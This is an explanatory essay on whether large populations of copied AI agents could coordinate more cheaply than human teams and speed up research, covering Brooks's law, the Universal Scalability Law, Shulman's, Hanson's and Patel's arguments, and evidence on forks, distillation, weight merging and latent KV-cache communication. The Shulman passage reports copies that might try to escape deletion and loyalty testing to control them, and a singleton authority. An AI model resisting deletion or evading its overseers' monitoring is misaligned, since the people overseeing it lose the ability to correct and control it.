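# Could Large Populations of AI Agents Coordinate Far Better Than Humans, and Would That Speed Up Research?

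## Why large research teams lose effort to coordination

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and a task, and can take many steps without a human. An agent population is a group of many agents, often copies of one model, that developers run at the same time on common or related tasks. Some forecasters argue that agent populations would coordinate with far less effort than human organisations do, and that research would speed up as a result. Their argument assumes that human groups lose much effort to working together, and that the causes may not apply to software. Economists and engineers have studied those causes since at least the 1930s.

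Coordination cost is the effort or output that a group loses by dividing work among many workers instead of leaving it to one. Teams accept this loss because one person is slow and nobody knows enough to develop a modern drug or computer chip alone. How fast the loss grows with team size determines whether the hundredth researcher adds as much as the tenth, or adds nothing.

### Five parts of the cost

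Coordination cost has five parts: dividing the work, passing on knowledge, aligning incentives, avoiding duplicated work and combining results.

People get better at a task by concentrating on it, which is a reason to divide work finely. But the economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits how finely work is divided. They give the example of historians. A historian who covered only a few years would know those years better, but would have to coordinate with several others because events continue from one year to the next. Historians who cover longer, more self-contained periods are less expert but don't need to coordinate as much.

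Specialists also have to pass on what they know. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Jones (2009) argued that innovators rely more on teamwork as each one's expertise narrows. The invention of the microprocessor is an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. The idea could not progress until it reached Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how, according to the account that Jones quotes.

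Members of a team may also want different things. In a 2010 talk, *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, Cummings listed ways in which research partners' institutions differ. They rank journals differently, give different weight to being first author, and some promote people for work within a discipline while others reward work across disciplines. Partners who agree on the science can therefore still disagree about which paper to write. Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem, meaning the loss that arises when a worker's aims or knowledge differ from those of whoever assigns the work. Becker and Murphy add that it tends to worsen as teams grow, because each member gets a smaller share of the output and so has more reason to shirk.

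Then there is duplication. Laboratories that crowd into one specialty partly repeat each other's work, and in Jones's model of innovation each researcher's rate of new ideas falls as a power of the number of researchers in the same specialty. Suppose the power is one half. Four laboratories chasing the same result would then produce only twice the new ideas of one laboratory, and a hundred would produce ten times as many. (Losses of this kind are one reason why growth economists put an exponent, λ, on the number of researchers.)

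Planners easily forget to allow time for combining results, as programming teams have found. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks drew on his experience managing the development of a large IBM operating system. His rule of thumb gives a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing, with a quarter of the total reserved for testing the whole system once all its components are ready. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had allowed half their time for testing, but most ended up spending that much on it.

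These losses are hard to measure in real science, but *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects did better at producing knowledge, building tools and training students when the investigators divided up responsibility and transferred knowledge among themselves. Projects that spanned more universities did less of this, which statistically explained their weaker results. Universities were not assigned to projects at random, so harder projects may have drawn in more partners. Still, the pattern suggests that part of the loss comes from coordination that teams needed but skipped, which a count of meeting hours would miss.

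### Brooks's law

Brooks argued that person-months, the unit managers commonly use to measure a job, track its cost but not its progress. Twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve only if they don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. When the steps of a task must be done in order, adding workers doesn't speed it up at all.

Most development work lies in between, and communication adds two kinds of effort to it. Each worker has to learn the technology, the aims and the plan individually, so the training effort rises in proportion to headcount. Talking to each other takes more effort. If each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, the effort rises with the number of pairs, which for n workers is n(n−1)/2. A team of 10 has 45 pairs and a team of 100 has 4,950, so ten times the people means 110 times the pairs.

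Brooks worked through what happens when a manager ignores this. Three people have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months. The first milestone, due after one month, takes two. If only that first part was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the experienced workers spends the third month training them, so three person-months go into unplanned work. The team must also redivide the job among five people instead of three, which throws away some finished work and lengthens the final testing. At the end of the third month, well over seven person-months of work remain, and five trained people have one month to do it. The product is about as late as if the manager had added nobody. Brooks drew from this the rule that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," known as Brooks's law.

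Brooks called this wording an outrageous oversimplification, and it covers only late projects. A manager who hires everyone on the first day still has to train them but has no half-finished work to divide again. The count of channels also assumes that everybody must deal with everybody. A strict chain of command over 100 people needs only 99 links, one from each person except the one at the top to a superior, rather than 4,950. Much of what organisations do can be understood as an attempt to get closer to 99 without losing too much.

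### Why organisations look the way they do

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices could in principle direct all production. Coase's answer was that using the market is costly, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer cannot specify far in advance what the worker should do, as is generally true of research. Coase also asked why one big firm does not produce everything, and answered that as a firm grows, each additional transaction may cost more to organise, and overstretched managers may use people and equipment less well. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or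 having another firm organise it, which implies that firms would grow if the cost of organising fell.

Becker and Murphy describe a similar balance within a team. In their model, identical workers split a range of tasks evenly, so each worker in a bigger team covers a narrower set and gets better at it. This specialisation raises output per worker, but bigger teams also lose more per worker to shirking, to members who hold up the others to extract a larger share, and to miscommunication. The best team size is the one at which the gain from one more specialist equals the added loss. Without these coordination losses, the best team would include everyone in the market. Easier coordination therefore makes finer specialisation worthwhile, as well as saving time on existing jobs. In the model, growing knowledge also raises the value of specialists, which enlarges the best team even if coordination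 gets no easier.

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, describes a hierarchy as a way to economise on knowledge. It takes a lot of time and effort for everyone to learn everything, and also to find out who can solve a given problem. In a hierarchy, most workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem solvers. Similarly, in a laboratory, a doctoral student runs the standard procedures and goes to a senior scientist when something strange happens, so many students benefit from the senior scientist's rarer knowledge without having to acquire it. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg surveyed the later work in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* and reported that the evidence, which they described as nascent, had so far supported many of the theory's main implications.

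The three theories don't explain why research teams in particular have grown. Jones's explanation starts from the fact that knowledge, unlike property, is hard to pass on. Everyone is born with almost none, and each generation may have more to learn before reaching the frontier. Researchers can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower field and relying on teammates. US patents from 1975 to 1999 show signs of both. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. Inventors' age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Specialisation, measured by how rarely solo inventors switched fields between patents, rose by about 6% per decade.

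Travel and telephones could also explain why teams have grown, by making coordination easier. Differences between fields are better evidence for Jones's explanation, because patents that build on a larger tree of earlier patents tend to have more inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Jones's model also assumes that forming and running a team requires no resources, so the drag on growth it describes comes only from researchers' narrower expertise. The lost effort that Brooks describes would add to that drag.

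### The Universal Scalability Law

Computer engineers have a formula for the same trade-off, since processors that share a job also wait for each other and also fall out of step. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, introduced it in 1993, and Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derived it from the mathematics of queues. Applied to a team, it reads:

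team output = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

N is the number of workers, and the unit of output is what one worker produces alone. σ (sigma) is the fraction of the work that the team cannot divide among its members. κ (kappa) is the effort needed to keep pairs of workers in agreement. In *How to Quantify Scalability*, Gunther describes the σ term as waiting for shared resources and the κ term as the delay while copies of data become consistent through direct exchange. N(N − 1) is twice Brooks's count of channels, and Gunther explicitly makes the comparison with Brooks's law.

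When κ = 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the serial part of a job limits what extra processors can do. If a share σ of a job must proceed step by step and N workers split the rest evenly, the job takes σ + (1 − σ)/N of the time one worker would need. However large N becomes, that fraction never falls below σ, so output never exceeds 1/σ times one worker's. When κ is above zero, output peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls, because each added worker takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes.

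Take a team in which 2% of the work is serial, so that σ = 0.02, and let κ start at 0.0001.

| κ | Best team size | Output at that size | Output of 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99 | 25.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.00001 | 313 | 38.1 | 32.3 |
| 0 | no peak | approaches 50 | 47.7 |

At the higher κ, the team's output peaks at about 25 times one worker's, with 99 people. A thousand people would produce slightly less than ten. Cutting κ tenfold raises the peak to about 38 times one worker's output, with about 313 people. Eliminating κ would then add at most another 12, because the serial share caps output at 50 times one worker's, and getting close to that cap takes thousands of people. Halving the serial share would help more at that point. With σ = 0.01 and κ still at 0.00001, output peaks at about 61. Reducing communication overhead therefore helps a lot only until the serial share becomes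 the main limit.

*Coherence Penalty for Humans* (2018), a software engineer's post on the blog Wide Awake Developers, interprets κ for people as roughly the time they spend getting back to a common view of the project. Half a dozen people in one room may need only a weekly session at a whiteboard, while a large team across time zones needs documents, walkthroughs and presentations. Good design can lower κ without faster communication. If each group builds a component that accepts and produces data in an agreed format, the groups need to consult each other only when the format changes. Announcing a change to everyone at once also takes less time than explaining it in a series of private conversations.

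The analogy is imperfect. Engineers fit σ and κ to measured throughput, but the values in the table are illustrative, not estimates for any laboratory. The formula also treats every completed task as useful. Two groups that unknowingly ran the same experiment would count as twice the output, and if a group's incentives led it to work on the wrong question, that work would still count as output.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson proposed letting the job grow with the number of workers, N, which gives a speedup of σ + (1 − σ)N. With σ = 0.02, a thousand workers would then produce 980 times the output of one, compared with less than 48 times under Amdahl's law. Gunther notes that linear speedup has proved difficult to achieve in practice, even on computers. Which assumption fits research depends on the work. A field with many separate open questions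 can absorb more people by taking up more of the questions, but a single hard problem cannot absorb them in this way if each step depends on the result of the one before.

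## The argument that AI agents would coordinate far more cheaply

Coordination holds groups back in large part because people are slow to learn and to pass on what they know. An AI model's knowledge is easier to duplicate because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a developer can copy like any other file. The developer can also copy an agent's context, the text and data it holds in working memory during a task, so that a second agent starts from the point the first had reached.

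The case for cheap coordination builds on this and has five premises:

1. Developers can copy a trained agent with its knowledge and context intact.
2. Copies exchange information faster and more fully than people do.
3. Copies pursue the same aim, so they need little bargaining or monitoring.
4. The losses that remain grow slowly as the number of agents rises.
5. Research has enough useful work for the extra agents to do at the same time.

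If all five hold, automated research would go faster than a headcount comparison suggests. Such a comparison works out how many human researchers a given amount of computing power could replace, then asks how much faster a field would move with that many more people. The answer already includes the losses that people suffer in groups. With the exponent of one half from the earlier example of crowded laboratories, a hundredfold increase in researchers gives only ten times the output. Agents that lost less to duplication and coordination might have an exponent of 0.8, which would give about forty times. (Both exponents are illustrative.)

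Some people at AI companies expect to run such systems soon. Lermen (2026) cites a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that there will be a fully automated multi-agent research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028.

Copying, fast communication and shared aims affect how any two agents work together, but they don't guarantee that losses will grow slowly when there are a million agents. In the earlier example of the Universal Scalability Law, with a serial share of 2% and κ (the effort of keeping pairs in agreement) at 0.0001, the most productive team had 99 members. If agents cut κ a thousandfold, the most productive team would have about 3,100 members, only 32 times as many. Even with that lower κ, a million agents that all had to stay in agreement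 would together produce about eight times what one produces alone. To use a million agents well, a developer would also have to arrange the work so that most of them never need to consult each other, as human organisations already try to do.

### Why the agents need not be smarter than people

None of the five premises requires an agent to be smarter than a person. With κ at 0.0001, a laboratory of 100 people produces about 25 times what one of them would produce alone. If 100 agents did the same jobs exactly as well but needed only a tenth of the effort to stay in agreement, they would produce about 32 times as much as one working alone.

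*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google, describes it as highly plausible that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) could emerge from groups of agents that individually fall short of it. The paper compares these groups to corporations, which do things that no single employee could.

Individual ability still matters, because agents have to be good enough to do the research. Developers may also have to choose between better agents and more of them. *AGIs as collectives* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, raises this possibility for developers who train many AIs together.

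### From brain emulations to digital minds

The idea is older than today's language models. Early versions concerned brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

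Part of their advantage would come from always working at their best. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and focused, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It would require deleting enormous numbers of emulations, and members of a superorganism would accept deletion, while self-interested emulations would try to escape it.

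Shulman distinguished this gain, which might act as a one-time multiplier on output, from gains that build up. For example, an organisation could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, keep whichever performed best, and start the next round from there. The distinction still matters in forecasts of research speed. The economist Phil Trammell, for instance, expects automation to bring one large jump in coordination.

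Shulman proposed using testing and deletion to keep copies reliably loyal. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so an organisation could test some of them exhaustively and then trust the rest. It would delete each working copy after a limited time, before experience could change its values. Copies managed this way could staff a government or enforce a treaty between rival states. On a larger scale, these methods might produce a singleton, a single authority able to settle the world's coordination problems. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

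In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) lists four cooperative advantages: copying, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills. Sotala cites an average cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18, and most people need two or three decades before they can do productive work. A copied digital mind needs no upbringing, and the only cost of copying it is access to the hardware that runs it. Developers might also transfer individual skills between minds, to the extent that they could package those skills as self-contained modules.

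Speed is only part of Sotala's argument about communication. People misunderstand each other because the same word brings different concepts to mind. Copies of an AI have very similar concepts, so they should misunderstand each other less, even if they exchange no more words than people do.

On cooperation, Sotala started from Mancur Olson's work on free riding in large groups, a problem much like the shirking Becker and Murphy described. Copies with one goal and no self-interest would have no reason to shirk, so nobody would have to police them. But Sotala noted that copying requires enough hardware and that nearly all the other advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. Emulations of ordinary people might cooperate no better than people do now.

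The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the group version "collective superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the wiki entry *Collective superintelligence*, he defined it as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. That is a high bar, since companies and scientific fields are also cognitive systems of a kind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom expected such a system to do best on tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel. He also listed several advantages of digital minds, including easy duplication, the well-aligned goals that could result from it, and, for some kinds of AI, shared memories. The guide uses finding a fact on the internet as an example of a task that divides badly. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed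 would find the fact ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one.

The economist Robin Hanson described a society of emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers train one em and then make many copies, usually copying whole teams together. Copies that last no more than a working day do most of the work. Using these short-lived copies cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever they would have learned from their tasks. All copies of the same original person form a clan, and they trust each other more than families or identical twins do today.

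Hanson also expects this trust to cause problems. Clan members inside a firm may favour each other, which Hanson considers a worse problem than family nepotism is now, so firms would need strong policies against nepotism. Shifting coalitions of clans may also make lobbying expensive. Even if copies share an aim, the organisation that runs them may not share it, and might have to keep monitoring them.

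### Patel's fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied these ideas to descendants of today's language models in a 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two former AI forecasters. Patel imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including management, and can do essentially anything a human can. He was 25% sure that the description was roughly right.

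In Patel's account, Google could run a million AI software engineers with the skills, judgement and unwritten know-how of its best engineers. It could spread the cost of training over all of them, so it could justify training them much more deeply than any human, with doctoral-level knowledge of every relevant field. Google could also copy a small team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

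Patel expects copying to change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, so the company has 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all of them, review every code change and answer every customer. Patel argues that the firm would have no principal-agent problem among its workers, because they would all want what the chief executive wants. But the problem would get worse between the AI managers, who know everything about the firm, and outside shareholders, who know roughly nothing.

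Copies that do different jobs soon know different things, so Patel's firm also needs a way to combine their knowledge. He proposes "mega-Sundar", a central model that keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. The copies could send back written summaries or latent representations, which are the numbers a model computes internally before it produces words. The firm might even add a particular insight by editing the central model's weights directly. Patel thinks the result would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." He suggests it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for this one executive, which could simulate the outcomes of many strategies before choosing one.

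Merging is a much bigger assumption than copying. Developers copy models routinely, but Patel's main precedent for merging is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers who are all doing the same task. A firm's copies would be doing thousands of different tasks. Patel also argues in a footnote that having to put a thought into a limited number of symbols forces the sender to compress it into an insight, so firms may prefer not to have copies exchange everything.

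Patel's last point is that an automated firm could copy its culture and its best departments, so good ways of organising work could spread much faster than they do now. The writer Gwern Branwen had asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that they consist of people, who can't be copied.

In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a podcast interview from the same year, the three collaborators disagreed about which advantage matters most. Erdil said the principal-agent problem might go away because developers can shape an AI system's preferences, whereas employers can only choose among workers. Patel thought incentives mattered less than the difficulty of sharing information and keeping one coherent vision across a large organisation. Erdil agreed, but added that human firms may need a shared vision partly because incentives within them conflict.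 Apart from growth in the number of workers and machines, Erdil thought replication mattered most, because an AI system could learn once and then run everywhere, while every human has to learn from scratch.

### How far the claim goes

Coordination among AI agents could take less effort for a team of a given size, little enough to make much larger teams useful, or so little that team size has no practical limit. People who favor the general argument often defend only one of these claims.

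Hanson has defended little more than the first claim. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, he accepted that copies of one intensively trained em would find it easier to agree on values and could therefore "coordinate a bit better". But he saw no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales, since agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly. It seemed to him that property rights, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the gains Shulman described. A firm that keeps values identical by allowing only brief copies of one central em also loses the improvements that come from copies adapting to different tasks, because there may be no easy way to merge the adapted minds. *The Age of Em* goes somewhat further and predicts larger firms, although Hanson expects them to put more effort into coordination.

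Patel expects automated firms to become much larger than today's, following Coase's reasoning that firms grow when organising work internally gets cheaper. He doesn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because internal planning needs an outside measure of success. Profits and losses provide that measure, but a firm that grows too large may no longer be guided by them. In the interview, Besiroglu added that a bigger economy has more information to process as well as more capacity to process it. As an example, Patel said he thought Apple today could plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk but not the present world economy.

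Shulman comes closest to claiming that there is no practical limit on the size of a coordinated group, arguing that superorganisms could in principle join to govern the world. The perfect cooperation Sotala describes has no obvious size limit either. But both writers are describing freedom from conflict, and a billion copies could all keep the same treaty yet be unable to divide one research problem into a billion parts. On a problem of fixed size, the steps that have to happen in order would still limit their output.

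### Collective intelligence and collective stupidity

Patel's firm works much like a single mind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect large gains from groups of agents, but they think intelligence comes from interaction between different perspectives. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. The Sumerian system worked even though a scribe who kept its grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy.

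They expect agents to continue this pattern. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give them different subtasks and recombine the results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. Their evidence comes mostly from inside single models. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer, produce something like a debate among several viewpoints. They deliberately encouraged such conversation and found that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. This supports the value of disagreement, but it is weaker evidence about agent populations, because a debate within one model's reasoning avoids most of the overhead of coordinating separate agents.

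Evans and colleagues favour large agent populations for reasons that fit poorly with the premise of shared aims, since they see conflict as useful. They also want developers to put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. These institutions would have defined roles, like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. They would take effort to run, so billions of agents organised this way might be very capable without being especially easy to coordinate.

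Network scientist Petter Holme questioned the starting point of Evans and colleagues' argument in a March 2026 blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, which he presented as a friendly reply. Holme argues that although humans can solve problems together that no individual could, groups also produce collective stupidity. As evidence that collective intelligence doesn't really scale, he cites the diminishing returns on investment in academic science. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now balance, in which case agents trained on human knowledge would get stuck where humans do, but he says nobody yet knows whether this is true. He would also prefer people to stop arguing from analogies with human society, as he admits he did himself, because AI may soon stop resembling it.

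Holme's warning about analogies applies more to Evans and colleagues than to Patel. Patel's premises about copying, communication and shared aims rest on differences between software and people, so they don't need an analogy. The warning does apply to his argument that larger populations produce more ideas, because he uses human history to support it.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about why returns in science have fallen. One estimated, from lists of significant advances, that the number of advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. This commenter blamed organisation, arguing that scientists cannot absorb or even notice most of each other's work. Another, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a sheet on a base with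 a few wires attached. Some years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking several nearly perfect layers, placing wires precisely and then destroying the base underneath. If organisation is the main problem, agents that coordinate with little effort could speed science up a great deal. They would gain less if the easy discoveries have gone, because they would face the same harder experiments that people do.

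## Copying knowledge and exchanging messages between agents

Commercial coding agents already copy themselves in roughly the way the first premise requires. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can pass part of its work to helpers called subagents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes one kind, a fork, which runs on the same model as its parent and starts with the same standing instructions, the same tools and the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's Codex also has forks. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) describes how the software gives a new agent a snapshot of the parent's history and then lets it run independently.

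### What a copy receives and what it lacks

Claude Code can also start a fresh subagent. It usually has the same weights as its parent, but it doesn't receive the conversation or the contents of files the parent has read. Its position is closer to a new employee's, since it starts with a message from the parent describing the task and the project's memory files, which hold standing notes and rules.

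| What a newcomer needs | Fork | Fresh subagent | New employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and skill | In the weights | In the weights | Years of education |
| Background on the project | The parent's whole conversation | A task message and memory files | Weeks or months of reading and asking |
| Files and logs | Same tools as the parent | Whatever its tools can open | Whatever colleagues share |
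| What others learn later | Nothing until someone passes it on | Nothing until someone passes it on | Nothing until someone passes it on |

A fork needs none of the training that Brooks's new hires did, and the hundredth fork knows the project as well as the first. It is also cheaper than briefing a fresh subagent on the same background, because it can reuse the computation its parent did when reading that text. (It also starts with any mistaken beliefs its parent had picked up.)

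The last row of the table is the same for all three. After the split, the parent's conversation receives only a fork's final result, not everything the fork read or tried. If one fork discovers that a data file is corrupt, the others will keep using the file until they hear about it.

As the number of copies grows, keeping them all informed soon takes a lot of reading. Suppose each copy learns one thing that takes 500 tokens to write down (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write). With 100 copies, each would have to read 49,500 tokens to stay current. With 1,000 copies, each would have to read 499,500 tokens, about half of a million-token context. The total amount of reading grows with the number of pairs, as in Brooks's count of channels. Copying removes the need to teach newcomers what the parent already knew, but it doesn't reduce the reading needed to share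 what the copies learn afterward.

Current models get worse as their context fills up, so having one agent do everything doesn't avoid the problem. *Glite ARF* (2026), which presents a system for running research with coding agents, therefore gives research, planning, implementation, analysis and reporting a separate context each. If a research agent reads fifty paper summaries, for example, they stay out of the planner's context. The system ran up to twelve sessions at once on one computer. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, adds that splitting work saves memory, because an agent that does five independent subtasks in a row still has the first four in its context when it reaches the fifth. Epoch AI expects large gains only where subtasks need little shared context. It believes most economically relevant tasks are like this, but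 says the actual share is an open question.

### Written notes and shared files

The simplest way to pass on what an agent learns later is to write it down. Agents also do this for themselves. *Quine* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can save its progress outside its context, for example to files, and then restart the same task with a clean context.

Notes leave out whatever the writer didn't think worth including, which might be a failed attempt or a slightly odd measurement. Longer notes leave out less but take up more of the reader's context. Anthropic warns that detailed results from many subagents can take up a lot of the parent agent's context. People who write reports for busy managers face the same tradeoff between detail and length.

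Agents have a big advantage over people when a note turns out to be too short, because the parent agent can often go back and ask the subagent that wrote it. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript, for 30 days by default, and the parent can resume most subagents with their full history of actions, results and reasoning. A company can't question an engineer who left last year, and an engineer who stayed will have forgotten a lot.

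### Training the knowledge into the weights

A developer can instead fine-tune the model (train it further) on what some of the agents have learned. The developer needs to do this only once, and every agent can then run on the updated weights without reading anything.

Sharing knowledge between copies becomes difficult when they have learned different things separately. Critics of the argument that copies can coordinate easily object that separately fine-tuned copies don't combine cleanly, because training on one task can damage performance on another. If so, agents that specialise would gradually stop being copies of one another. Giving every agent its own fine-tuned model would also take too much memory. According to *ForkKV* (2026), operators mostly avoid this by keeping one shared model and attaching small task-specific modules to it.

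AI developers now combine specialist models through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the specialists, called teachers. In the version they currently favour, the student attempts a task itself. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards those of the specialist for that kind of task. This corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two experts this way, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

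Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, measured how much skill survives when specialist models are combined into one. They trained six specialists from the same model, in areas such as general reasoning, perception and business tasks that require tools. Then they tried to put all their skills back into a single model of the original size.

| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
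|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Best method of merging weights | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Six specialists, each in its own area | 73.67 | 100% |

This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, since one model can hold nearly everything that six specialists learned. But the specialists had gained only 3.57 points on average, so there was little to lose. The method also needs a training run and a large set of practice tasks for each specialty, and the teachers take up a lot of memory. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers, with 250 billion parameters each, could not all fit on the accelerators at once, so the developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded each one when they needed it.

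Patel's central model would have to do this for thousands of agents, perhaps every day. Distilling a dozen specialists falls far short of that. It looks more like a company occasionally retraining all its staff, except that the retraining works on everyone at once.

### Merging weights directly

Merging combines models without further training. In the simplest version, a developer averages each weight across several fine-tuned models. This takes almost no compute, so it would be the ideal way for copies to pool their learning if it worked reliably.

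Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that merging specialist models often loses some of their skill. They fine-tuned models on eight language tasks and merged them with five methods, most of which typically lost 10–25% of the specialists' performance. The loss depended mainly on the task. For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy at recognising duplicate questions fell from 88.0% to 63.2% under all five methods, while four of the five kept accuracy at judging a text's sentiment above 94%, compared with 96.0% before merging. They also merged 25 random groups of eight specialists. In about two-thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models' performance.

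They argue that merges fail when models trained on different tasks have come to represent text internally in incompatible ways. Direct conflicts between the weights barely predicted which merges would fail. They also derived, under certain assumptions, a minimum distortion for any method that takes a weighted average. If the tasks' internal representations lie up to a distance Δ apart in d dimensions, the distortion is at least Δ² · d/(2(d + 1)), which is close to Δ²/2 when d is large.

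Two other findings are a problem for a firm that wants its copies to learn a lot before pooling what they know. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language specialists trained for 2,048 steps did better on their own tasks than those trained for 256 steps (81.9% against 78.2%), but models merged from them were at least 2.4 points worse. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from merging fall roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of specialists, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

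Merging can still be useful. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that cautious methods often produced a model with better general abilities than any of the models they combined. These methods stay close to the original weights, which probably explains why they do little harm but may also mean that they keep little of what was special about each copy. The method in *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) improves merges by first adjusting each specialist to behave like the original model on the other specialists' tasks. Liang and colleagues start distillation from a merge made by plain averaging, because it brings the student's predictions closer to its teachers'. So the objection is mostly right about merging but mostly wrong about distillation, at least for a handful of specialists.

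### Why text is a narrow channel

The second premise is that copies exchange information faster and more fully than people do. The claim about speed is easy to support, even for agents that communicate in ordinary text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with two very small models. One took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, and the other took 0.03 seconds to read 332 tokens, including that message. A person would need about a minute to read that much.

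It is less clear whether the exchange is fuller. Before a model produces a token, it computes a hidden vector, a list of thousands of numbers that represents the text so far. It turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The receiving model gets only that token, without the likely alternatives or the first model's uncertainty, and has to build its own internal representation from it. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits of information, while the hidden vector behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits.

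This comparison exaggerates the loss, because capacity is not the same as useful content and a message can be any length. An agent that is only 60% confident can write that down. The more serious problem is that the sender may not know which details the receiver will need. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a coding model tells a writing model where to insert some text. The coding model has represented a piece of markup as a paragraph separator, but its instruction doesn't make this clear, so the writing model puts the text in the wrong place.

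### Passing internal states directly

Copies of one model could avoid words by exchanging internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and it serves as the model's working memory. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that passes it from agent to agent:

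1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions.
2. It then "thinks" for up to 80 steps without choosing any words. At each step, the software adjusts its last hidden vector slightly and feeds it back in as the next input.
3. The software copies the agent's KV cache from every layer and places it in front of the second agent's own cache.
4. The second agent continues as if it had done the earlier reading and thinking itself. Only the last agent in the chain writes an answer in words.

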